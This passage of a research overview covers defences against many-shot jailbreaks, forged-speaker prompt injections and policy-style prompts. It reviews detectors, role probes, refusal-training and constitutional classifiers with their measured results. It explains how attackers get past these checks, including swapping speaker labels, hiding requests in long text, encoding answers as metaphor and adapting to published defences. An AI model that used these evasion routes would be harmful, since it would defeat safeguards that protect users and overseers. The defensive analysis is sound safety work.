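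None of these figures is a false positive rate, since Gupta and Tembey set no threshold. The AUC for successful attacks compares them with harmless documents, not with failed attacks. The overall AUC depends on the mix of attacks, and the researchers replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked. The shared template rules out template differences as an explanation, but Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that differences in wording, length or source could still explain some of the results.

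### What a flag should trigger

A service that refuses every flagged prompt needs the lowest false positive rate. At 1%, people who send 20 harmless prompts a day would be wrongly refused about once every five days on average. The errors aren't spread evenly, so most people would notice nothing, while a developer who pastes configuration files might be refused several times a day. A refused chat user can at least rephrase. When an agent's tool output is flagged, the usual responses are to drop the output or to stop and ask a human, and Liu counts both as a lost task.

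More false alarms are tolerable if a slower, better judge checks the flagged prompts. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 took about a second per prompt and cost $0.94 per 1,000 prompts. At that price, checking the 10,089 flagged prompts in the example above would cost about $9.50, compared with $940 for all million prompts. Longer prompts cost more. At GPT-5.4's list price, reading 70,000 tokens costs about 18 cents, so the total would be nearly $1,800 if every flagged prompt were that long.

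The second judge helps only if it doesn't repeat the detector's mistakes. GPT-5.4 flagged 25% of harmless requests in structured layouts. If the second judge upheld false alarms at that rate, about 2,500 harmless prompts would still be refused. At GPT-5 mini's rate of 1%, about 100 would be refused, and nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct.

Human review is the most labor-intensive option. At one minute per flag, 10,089 flags take 168 hours to review, and the 1,090 flags at a false positive rate of 0.1% take 18 hours.

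Logging a flag without acting on it doesn't stop the attack, but it can be used with the highest false positive rate because it doesn't immediately inconvenience anyone. Logging is most useful for finding accounts that repeatedly attempt attacks. However, if flags are counted per account, an application that sends a harmless template that triggers the flag thousands of times will collect more flags than most attackers.

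The detection rate that matters also depends on how a service responds to flags. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a monitor with a 1% false positive rate caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output but only 81.5% of all attempts. The higher rate matters for a service that wants to block harmful answers. A service that logs flags to find attackers early also needs to catch failed attempts.

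## How well does detection hold up when the template changes?

The many-shot team at Anthropic realised that a company could detect their attack by its repeated speaker labels, so they tested whether the attack depended on those labels. Using the insult test, they tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating both into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer".

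Under every layout, the negative log-likelihood of an insulting answer fell along a power law with about the same slope. Only the intercept, C, changed substantially, and the changes seemed to make the attack stronger. Anil and colleagues suggest that safety training had mostly used the standard labels, so it had less effect when other labels were used. They also found that, as the model read more dialogues, its internal representations of the substitute labels became more like those of the standard ones, apparently because the model infers from the examples which label belongs to which speaker.

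They inferred that an attacker who has to give up one layout can switch to another and still succeed with a long enough prompt. If the new layout multiplies C by c, and K is zero, the attacker needs c^(1/a) times as many dialogues to reach the same probability. With a = 0.3, as in the invented example above, an attack that needed 256 dialogues would still work after a 10% change in C, but it would need about 352 dialogues if C rose and about 180 if C fell.

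The evidence for this inference is thin. The experiment used one dataset, and Claude 2.0 had only weak resistance to producing insults. The chart stops short of 128 dialogues, and it shows the likelihood of particular answers, not how often the model insulted anybody. The researchers also didn't run a detector. All three variants still alternate two labels throughout, so a program that counts lines with the same opening would probably flag them all. The experiment therefore shows that searching for particular labels is a weak defence, but it provides little evidence about searching for regularity.

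*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* argues that the attack doesn't depend on particular formatting, because it has worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. That is weak evidence about formatting, since Anil's team wrote each prompt to resemble a normal conversation with the target model. The essays and mock Latin that weakened some models are better evidence, since they contained no dialogue labels.

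### Features an attack can drop and features it needs

A detector stays useful longer when attackers can't remove the feature it looks for without weakening the attack. They can replace a speaker label and lose almost nothing, but cutting a many-shot prompt from 200 dialogues to 20 usually removes most of its effect.

| Attack | Features it can drop | Features it needs | Harmless text with the needed features |
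|---|---|---|---|
| Long dialogues | Speaker labels, their language, the division into turns | Many examples or a lot of text | Transcripts, labelled examples, long documents |
| Forged markers | The exact marker strings | Text that passes for another speaker | Emails and support tickets |
| Policy-style prompts | The file format and field names | Possibly a claim to set the rules | Developers' own settings |

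The features an attack can drop tend to be specific and so rare in ordinary prompts, which means a detector that looks for them raises few false alarms. The features an attack needs are general, and harmless prompts often share them. A developer therefore has to choose between a detector that is precise until attackers change their template and one that lasts longer but flags more harmless prompts.

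Even the number of examples in a long-dialogue attack can vary. Newer methods need only about ten, and Anil and colleagues needed fewer dialogues when they added another kind of jailbreak. The number also depends on the target model. Refusal training that raises C forces attackers to write longer prompts, and fewer harmless prompts are that long. A length check should therefore work better on a model that already refuses well, at least against the classic version of the attack.

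Edelman and colleagues found that imitations of a template's markers often fool models, even without the exact strings or reserved tokens. On most of the models that Zhan and colleagues tested, however, the attack was much weaker without reserved tokens. Style alone can still produce much of the effect, as in Ye and colleagues' work on forged reasoning. A detector could look for text in a user's voice inside a tool's output, but nearly every email an agent reads contains such text.

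The file format is the easiest part of a policy-style prompt to change. *PICO* (2025), a proposal for a more secure model design, describes the same attack written as JSON, XML or role-play dialogue, and notes that simple keyword filters can miss it. All these versions include a claim to set the model's rules. But some formats weaken refusals without any claim to authority, so developers can't yet know whether the attack needs this claim or whether a detector could rely on it.

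### Detectors meet layouts they were not trained on

A trained detector learns whatever features separate attacks from harmless text in its training data, even if those features are incidental to the attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested this with harmless notices written in attack templates. In one classifier's standard training data, two of these templates appeared only in attacks. At its default threshold, the classifier flagged a median of 92% of the harmless notices in those two templates when they appeared in applications included in its training data, and 69% in new applications.

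The researchers then added harmless notices, all in one template, to the training data. The new classifier flagged only 10% or 11% of harmless notices in that template. In the two other templates, it still flagged 49% in familiar applications and 21% in new ones. So the classifier had partly learned that layout isn't evidence of an attack, but it had learned this best for the template in the new examples.

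The obvious remedy is to include harmless examples in every template. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier with downloadable weights. Its developers put the same wrappers, including role-play, encodings, JSON, XML and tables, around both harmful and harmless requests. The wrapper then carries no information about the label, so the classifier has to judge the request. This approach deliberately gives up form as a clue, and it covers only wrappers that the developers thought to include.

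It is also hard to predict which new prompts will cause trouble. When Fomin held out whole datasets, his probe's accuracy fell by 25.4 percentage points on one (from 94.5% to 69.1%) and by 1.2 on another. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent without having trained on them, while the probe on the small Qwen3.5 2B caught none. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training data, which changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

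Length alone can defeat a detector, even one that looks for harmful requests rather than suspicious layouts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They then placed such requests in code-filled prompts of about 900,000 tokens or more. The table gives percentages.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
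|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the scores of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring stretch of 10 tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

In the first row, a short request barely changes the average over 900,000 tokens of code, the same dilution that weakens whole-prompt perplexity filters. Taking the maximum over single tokens avoids this but produced false alarms on nearly half of the harmless long prompts. The 10-token version was a good compromise. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

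The 10-token probe was still sensitive to other changes of form. It missed 42.5% of the harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, about five times its miss rate on short attacks. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on long documents and found that most either flagged nearly every input or missed the injections entirely. Results on short prompts are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work in a million-token window.

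### How detectors age

Attackers' templates also change without any plan to evade a particular detector, because people find new ones and share them. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured the effect on detection using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The researchers used the first month of data to train a classifier based on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

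Weekly retraining prevented most of the misses. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged classifier caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and a version retrained each week on human labels caught 99.7%. A third version, retrained each week on labels it generated itself, also caught 99.7%. Self-labelling works if new jailbreaks resemble recent ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. It also needs a good initial classifier. When the self-labelling version started with one week of human labels and was retrained monthly, it caught 95.6% at a 0.3% false positive rate, against 95.5% with no retraining.

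Retraining helped much less against entirely new kinds of attack. For two automated methods that were absent from the data, the self-labelling detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. If it kept learning from its own labels, it would presumably train on the missed attacks as examples of harmless text.

These figures show how the detector ages under mild conditions. The researchers simulated most of the timeline by sampling from 76 templates on a website where users voted for jailbreaks, and paired each sample with a different harmful request. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. The rise to 5.5% therefore reflects how quickly people who copied templates in 2023 switched to new ones. Someone trying to evade the detector could presumably get past it sooner.

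In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much a defender can learn from a single example of a new attack. They tested defences against six kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot prompts, on three models of that time. For each kind, they gave a language model one successful prompt and had it write up to 1,000 similar ones, which they used to update a defence in several ways. The two most relevant here were fine-tuning Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and having a model write regular expressions that matched the attacks.

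The fine-tuned guard cut attackers' success rate by an average of 99.6% on new prompts of the same kind and 93.6% on variants that the researchers had held out. The regular expressions cut it more than 15-fold on the same kind of prompt but were much less effective on the variants, as one would expect if they match details that attackers can drop. On average, attacks on the guard succeeded about 12% of the time without the generated examples and 1.3% with them.

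The result for variants is less relevant to many-shot prompts than it looks. Some variants changed the form of the attack, for instance by using a different code to disguise the request, but the many-shot variant only added more dialogues. The guard could process at most 8,192 tokens and dropped the middle of anything longer, so its input may have changed little when dialogues were added. Peng and colleagues therefore didn't test whether a guard retrained on one dialogue layout detects attacks that use another.

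Adding examples of one attack can also weaken a detector against other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on MTK by replacing 200 of its 800 stored malicious prompts with examples of an attack that adds a strange string to a fixed template. They then reset the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught.

| Model | String attack, before | String attack, after | Eleven other kinds, before | Eleven other kinds, after |
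|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 | 100 | 78.5 | 72.7 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 | 100 | 56.3 | 49.2 |
| Mistral | 43.8 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 9.5 |

On three models, the new examples improved detection of the attack they illustrated but lowered performance elsewhere by 5 to 7 points. On Mistral, they made the detector worse at everything, including that attack. A developer who adds examples of the latest jailbreak should therefore retest the detector on all the older ones. Replacing the same 200 examples with ordinary malicious prompts left detection of the string attack almost unchanged on Llama 3 and Vicuna, so the gains there came from the new attack's form rather than from the replacement itself.

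Another approach is to monitor a stream of prompts for something new. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests a method called Persist-3 on streams of prompts, some of which include attacks from a source held out of its data. After the first alarm, all the remaining prompts in the stream are checked further. Persist-3 blocked 67.5% of the attacks that had previously succeeded on Llama 2, compared with 41.0% for MTK and 30.4% for Prompt Guard 2. A service can use the method only if it can group prompts into streams.

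### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

A score on a fixed test set estimates protection against people who reuse old attacks, because the attacks in the set were written before the defence existed or without regard to it. It is a poor estimate of protection against someone who can see that an attempt has failed and change the next one. This problem affects other detectors too, but form-based ones are easy to evade where they rely on features that an attacker can drop.

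*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defences that did well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, including the detector PIGuard, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The real gap is probably smaller, because the researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

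Adaptive tests can also make a defense look stronger than it is. *RAISED* (2026) trains agents to resist planted instructions and tests the resulting model with an automated attacker. The attacker succeeded too rarely to learn which attempts were better and improve. The paper doesn't count this as a sign of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. That seems right to me, because one successful adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one may only mean that the attacker was weak or gave up early.

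### What form-based detection is still good for

Many attackers copy a published prompt without changing it, and a detector that has stored the prompt will catch it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares incoming prompts with stored jailbreaks. It caught every attack that used AIM or DevMode, two well-known fixed templates, though the test also counted an attack as caught if the system flagged the model's answer. Copying matters because it lets people with little skill use an attack that took an expert to find.

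How much this is worth depends on who is attacking. If s is the share of attacks that are copies, and the detector catches a share d₁ of copies and d₂ of new attacks, then

overall detection rate = s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₂

Suppose the detector catches 99% of copies and 10% of new attacks. If 95% of attacks are copies, it catches about 95% overall. If only 75% are copies, it catches about 77%. Either figure might be good enough for a service worried about rude or embarrassing answers, but not for one where a single answer could do great harm, because the people most determined to get that answer are also the most likely to write a new attack. Peng and colleagues say that rapid retraining likewise works best when each failure does little damage and the defender has time to respond.

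Simple rules about form take little enough compute to run on every prompt, and they can be useful even if they don't stop an attacker. Finding a new layout takes time and test prompts, and each failed test gives the service another chance to notice the account.

A rule is much harder to evade when it targets a feature the attack needs. On Claude 2.0, blocking every prompt with more than 32 dialogues would have limited the plain many-shot attack to a success rate of about 18% at most, compared with up to 73% with 205 dialogues. Attackers could have evaded a rule that searched for the standard dialogue labels by changing the labels, but that wouldn't have helped them get past the 32-dialogue limit.

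## Which defences do not depend on the form of the prompt?

A limit of 32 dialogues would also block a support team that pastes in 300 labelled complaints. Developers can avoid this problem with defences that ignore the prompt's layout. They can train the model to resist the attack, add a warning or an example refusal to every prompt, check the model's activations for signs that it has mistaken one speaker for another, or judge whether the request and the answer are harmful.

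### Training the model to resist

In the 2024 many-shot study, ordinary safety training raised C, the height of the power-law curve, but didn't lower a, its slope, so a longer prompt could cancel the gain. Anil's team at Anthropic then trained models on the attack itself. One model learned to imitate harmless answers to many-shot prompts of up to ten dialogues. In another experiment, the team trained an early version of Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model, with many-shot prompts in place of the usual safety prompts. This training used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones.

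The results were the same as for ordinary training. *C* rose, but *a* hardly changed, and *K*, the floor of the curve, didn't rise significantly. Using the attack in up to half of the reinforcement-learning prompts made no qualitative difference.

The team also found that, after enough imitation training, adding more examples of harmless answers to the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave such answers without them. However, the model still learned harmful behaviour from harmful examples.

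A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reported that training could flatten the slope. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (who had also worked on the 2024 study) combined two measures on Llama 3.1 8B. The first was input cleaning, which strips the model's real speaker tags out of a user's text, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Half of the attack examples used the real tags, and half put a conversation with invented tags inside one user message. Each attack example ended with the assistant refusing or answering politely. They also added ordinary conversations and some number puzzles to preserve the model's conversational and in-context learning abilities.

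Each test prompt contained 48 dialogues (28 for one set of requests), and two language models judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate answers, averaged over the two judges.

| Requests | No defence | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, set 1 | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful, set 2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful, set 3 | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
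| Harmless, answered with insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because an 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to work out what invented tags mean. A larger model could probably do so, and Anil's team found that changing the labels did nothing to protect Claude 2.0.

On three of the four sets, the slope was flat or slightly reversed after fine-tuning, so extra dialogues no longer made a bad answer more likely. The fine-tuned model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a new pattern from examples just as well, but the judges more often preferred the original model's answers in long everyday conversations.

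Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the invented tags in their training data, without which the fine-tuned model didn't generalise. Prompt length could also explain it. Anil's team trained on prompts of up to ten dialogues and tested on prompts of up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 dialogues for harmful requests and 65 for insults, and tested on no more than 48. Their results show that the resistance carries over to new requests, but they didn't test it on prompts longer than those in training.

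Their projection gives some reason for doubt. On the first set of harmful requests, they expect the fine-tuned model to start failing at about 256 dialogues, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because they list the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 128,000-token prompts, so an attacker could test the projection today.

Other training methods have been less successful. Chen and colleagues tested MTSA and MUSE, two methods designed for attacks spread over several turns. On Llama 3.1 8B, MTSA lowered the success rate of many-shot prompts on HarmBench requests from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE lowered it to 25.0%. MUSE also raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, from 9% to 28%.

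### Adding text to every prompt

Anil's team also tested defences that add text to the prompt without changing the model. On deceptive requests, the attack with 205 dialogues succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Placing example refusals before the prompt lowered this to 54%, and placing a written warning both before and after it lowered it to 2%. The undefended rate for this category was 72.7% in the team's main experiment, so rates can differ by more than ten points between tests, but the warnings had a far larger effect than that. The team left the effect of the warnings on harmless prompts for later work.

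Example refusals can work much better when placed after the user's request. Chen and colleagues propose SafeEnd, which adds one fixed pair there, a question about getting past security checks and a short refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of 32-shot prompts from 63.5% to 4.2%. Chen and colleagues also tested inserting ten refusals into the prompt, which reduced the rate only to 55.0%.

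They then moved the SafeEnd pair to other positions. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 77.0 |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0 | 71.5 |
| Middle of the dialogues | 42.5 | 55.8 |
| After the request | 4.2 | 0.0 |

One refusal at the end did far more than ten elsewhere. This agrees with Dai and Patel's finding that the last examples have the most influence. It agrees less well with the theory behind Chen and colleagues' method, since their formula ignores the order of the examples.

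On longer prompts of up to 256 dialogues, the defence kept the success rate at or below 4.2% on all four models tested. The rate fell by fewer percentage points on stronger models because many-shot prompts seldom worked on them even without the defence. On GPT-4o, for instance, it fell from 10.2% to 4.5%.

SafeEnd had little effect on harmless requests. On XSTest, the share of them that Llama refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, and the share that Qwen2.5 7B refused rose from 19.3% to 19.7%. On OKTest, Qwen's refusal rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. Scores on mathematics, science and long documents fell by less than one point, and the extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot prompt.

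These small losses on ordinary tasks also help to rule out a trivial explanation of the defence's success. A model that has just read a question and its refusal might treat the conversation as finished, or answer the added question instead of the user's. Either behaviour would make every attack fail, but it should also have made the scores on ordinary tasks collapse.

Chen and colleagues didn't test SafeEnd against an attacker who knows about it. Two of their four attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, adjust to the model's replies from turn to turn, but their designers didn't build them to defeat SafeEnd. The paper lists more adaptive attackers as future work. Since the added text is fixed and published, an attacker can write a prompt that takes it into account. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they studied by adapting to them, so 4.2% is best read as the success rate of attackers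 who reuse existing attacks. The 2% for warnings also comes from an unmodified attack.

### Checking who the model thinks is speaking

Role spoofing leaves evidence whichever markers or phrases the attacker imitates. The server always has a record of which messages came from a tool. If the model's activations represent part of a tool's output as a message from another source, the text has misled the model about where it came from.

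Edelman and colleagues first tried quoting a passage to the model after a conversation and asking whether the user had sent it. On Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, this check caught every injection in a test of 1,000. But when the injected text also told the model how to answer such questions, the check caught only 25% of injections on Qwen and none on Gemma. The check also requires the model to generate an extra answer for each passage.

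They therefore trained linear probes to get the same information from the model's activations:

1. A program generates artificial conversations with user, assistant and tool turns, laid out in the model's real chat template. It fills the turns with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, leaving out special tokens.
2. The model reads these conversations. From each one, the program records the activations of every layer at eight random tokens in tool outputs and eight in user or assistant messages.
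3. The program fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups. If a(t) is the list of activations at token t, the classifier computes score(t) = w · a(t) + b, with w and b chosen so that the score is high for users and assistants and low for tools.
4. When a real tool output arrives, the detector scores each of its tokens and flags the output if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

Using the highest score means an attacker can't hide a forged message by surrounding it with ordinary text, as they could if the detector averaged the scores.

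Edelman and colleagues were surprised that random tokens worked best for training the probe. A likely reason is that in real conversations, tool outputs often look like data and users' messages often look like requests, so a probe can learn to recognise data without learning how the model represents a speaker. In random text, only the markers distinguish the speakers, so the probe has to find the part of the activations that represents what the model has inferred from the markers. If a forgery changes that representation, the probe's score changes too, even though its training data contained no forgeries.

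Ye and colleagues had also removed style as a clue, but they trained their probes on single messages. Edelman and colleagues used whole conversations, and say this change turned an inconsistent research tool into a working detector. Their probes outperformed the best of more than 100 variants of the older design. They also outperformed probes trained directly to separate injected conversations from clean ones, even though those probes had trained on injections similar to the ones in the test.

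On both models, the role probes caught more than 99% of successful injections, with no false alarms in 2,156 harmless runs and conversations. Edelman and colleagues counted an injection only if it had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, reasoning that a detector can safely miss the others. They measured false alarms at the threshold that worked best on the test data, so a service that set its threshold beforehand would probably see some. Very long tool outputs may also cause more false alarms, as long prompts did for Kramár and colleagues' single-token probe.

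The instruction that defeated the questions didn't affect the probes, which still caught every injection in that test. But that instruction targeted the questions, and Edelman and colleagues don't report an attacker who optimised a forgery to get past the probes themselves.

Role probes can detect only role spoofing. If a model correctly represents an email as an email but follows its instructions anyway, there is no discrepancy to detect. A jailbreak typed by the real user also produces no discrepancy. Neither does a many-shot prompt sent through the API as separate turns, because the invented turns are labelled as the assistant's in the server's record and represented that way in the model's activations.

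Gupta and Tembey adapted the probes of Ye and colleagues to measure how strongly outside text resembled a system message, which is closer to the aim of a policy-style prompt. The AUC was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for attacks that worked, and 0.63 and 0.76 for those that failed. The separation was much weaker than Edelman and colleagues achieved, but many of these attacks didn't pose as another speaker. Gupta and Tembey also placed the outside content inside the user's message, so a comparison with the server's record would have shown nothing wrong there.

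Anthropic already uses probes in its products. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the safety report published with the model, "prompt injection probes" check what a tool returns before the model uses it and flag text that resembles a planted instruction. The card describes the probes as looking for instructions rather than comparing speakers, so they can cover injections that don't impersonate anybody.

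The card reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that improves its prompts by trial and error. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. For models that reason before they answer, the table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

| Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 (23) | 2.09 (15) |
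| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 (13) | 0.18 (4) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 (8) | 0.41 (11) |

The probes removed about two thirds of the successful attacks on the two Opus models and almost none on Mythos 5. Most of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 comes from the models themselves. But Anthropic had optimised this attacker against earlier models, so the test may understate how well an attack optimised against Opus 5 would work. Forged user turns fooled Opus 5 every time in Edelman and colleagues' everyday tasks. That result is compatible with these low success rates, because those tests gave the attacker an unfiltered channel and a real user could have asked for any of the planted tasks.

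In some products, Anthropic pairs the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and never with both the probes and the classifier. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%.

### Judging the request and the answer

Content classifiers assess whether text is harmful, regardless of who is speaking. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Developers can cover a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples.

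The paper lists many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates. A successful attack produces an answer that contains dangerous instructions, and a classifier that reads the answer can recognise them whether the prompt held 200 invented dialogues, a policy file or mock Latin.

The original system added 23% to the computation needed to serve the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also found two ways around it. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a long harmless text, which got past the prompt classifier. Others had the model write its answer in a code or metaphor that looked harmless to a classifier that read only the answer.

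Such attacks also make the model less useful. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loss varies so much that attackers could probably find a version that weakens the model less.

Their solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Metaphors are easier to decode alongside the text that introduced them, and a request scattered in pieces often becomes recognisable once the model begins to reassemble it. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

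### How staged checks save computation

A service can save most of that cost by running a cheap check on everything and the expensive classifier only on what the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap check passes on a share e of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In the team's two-stage system, the smaller model cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger model's cost is 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43, and the smaller model accounts for 77% of it. Further savings therefore had to come from the smaller model.

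Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe on the activations of the model that writes the answer. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, they estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average computation fell to about 0.055, an eighth of 0.43.

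A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check by a more compute-intensive classifier. But that classifier never checks an attack that the probe misses, so the probe's threshold has to be low.

A probe that follows an answer as it appears is hard to train, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. An exchange labelled harmful may open with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat these as suspicious. To prevent this, the team averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens and gives the average at position t, z(t), the training weight

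weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. Suppose the averages at three positions are −4, −4 and 3. The last position gets 99.8% of the weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule concentrates the penalty on the most confident false alarm. The averaging stops a single odd token from triggering a flag.

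When the probe sends an exchange to the classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination worked better than either alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. Pairing two separate classifiers helped less because their outputs agreed more.

The team hired people to attack each version by looking for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if the model answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

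| System | Cost (older system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small model first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions at half the detail or more. But one high-risk jailbreak is too few to rank the systems precisely. If the final system were only as strong as the two-stage version before it, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one jailbreak nearly half the time. Better evidence comes from comparing the oldest system with the three newer ones together (13 jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against eight in 993,000). Experts outside the paid programme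 did find universal jailbreaks for the version with the small model first, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of prompts, and both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. The team measured the 0.05% by running the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. At that rate, a service would refuse 500 of every million prompts. Some of these refusals may be correct, so the false positive rate could be lower.

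These tests cover only one class of subject. A classifier trained on weapons content will let through a many-shot prompt that gets a model to insult its user or help with fraud, unless the developer also writes rules and trains it for those. Long prompts are also less well tested. In the experiments comparing probes with classifiers on stored jailbreaks, the team cut every exchange to 20,000 tokens, or about 60 many-shot dialogues. The human attackers could write what they liked, but the paper doesn't break down their attempts by method or length.

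### What each defence needs and covers

The table compares the four defences. Few of these studies tested forged speakers or policy-style prompts, so some entries for those attacks are inferences from how the defence works.

| | Training | Added text | Role probes | Content classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | The weights | Control of the prompt | Activations | The text, plus activations for the cheapest version |
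| Extra computation per prompt | None | Very little | Very little | A few per cent of the older system's cost, if staged |
| Long invented dialogues | Yes, at the lengths tested | Yes, against fixed attacks | No | Yes, on the subjects covered |
| Forged speakers | Only kinds resembling the training data | Untested | Yes, in tool output | Only if the result is harmful text |
| Policy-style prompts | Partly, if the system message has a conflicting rule | Untested | Weak evidence | Probably, on the subjects covered |

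Which defences someone can use depends largely on their access to the model. A company that builds an application on somebody else's model can add text to prompts and run its own classifier, but it usually can't change the weights or read the activations. A company that runs an open-weight model can use all four defences. Somebody who downloads the same model to misuse it can leave out everything except the training, and can undo the training with more fine-tuning.

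Content classifiers and role probes miss nearly opposite kinds of attack. A content classifier would miss a planted order to forward an email because nothing in it looks harmful, and a role probe would miss a real user's request for help with a weapon because there is no confusion about who is speaking. A service whose agents read strangers' documents and whose users may ask for dangerous information therefore has reason to run both. Both can reuse activations from the same pass through the model, so the second adds very little computation. Together they would still miss an instruction that the model correctly attributes to a stranger and follows anyway. Only training, a search for planted instructions or a check on the agent's actions can stop that.
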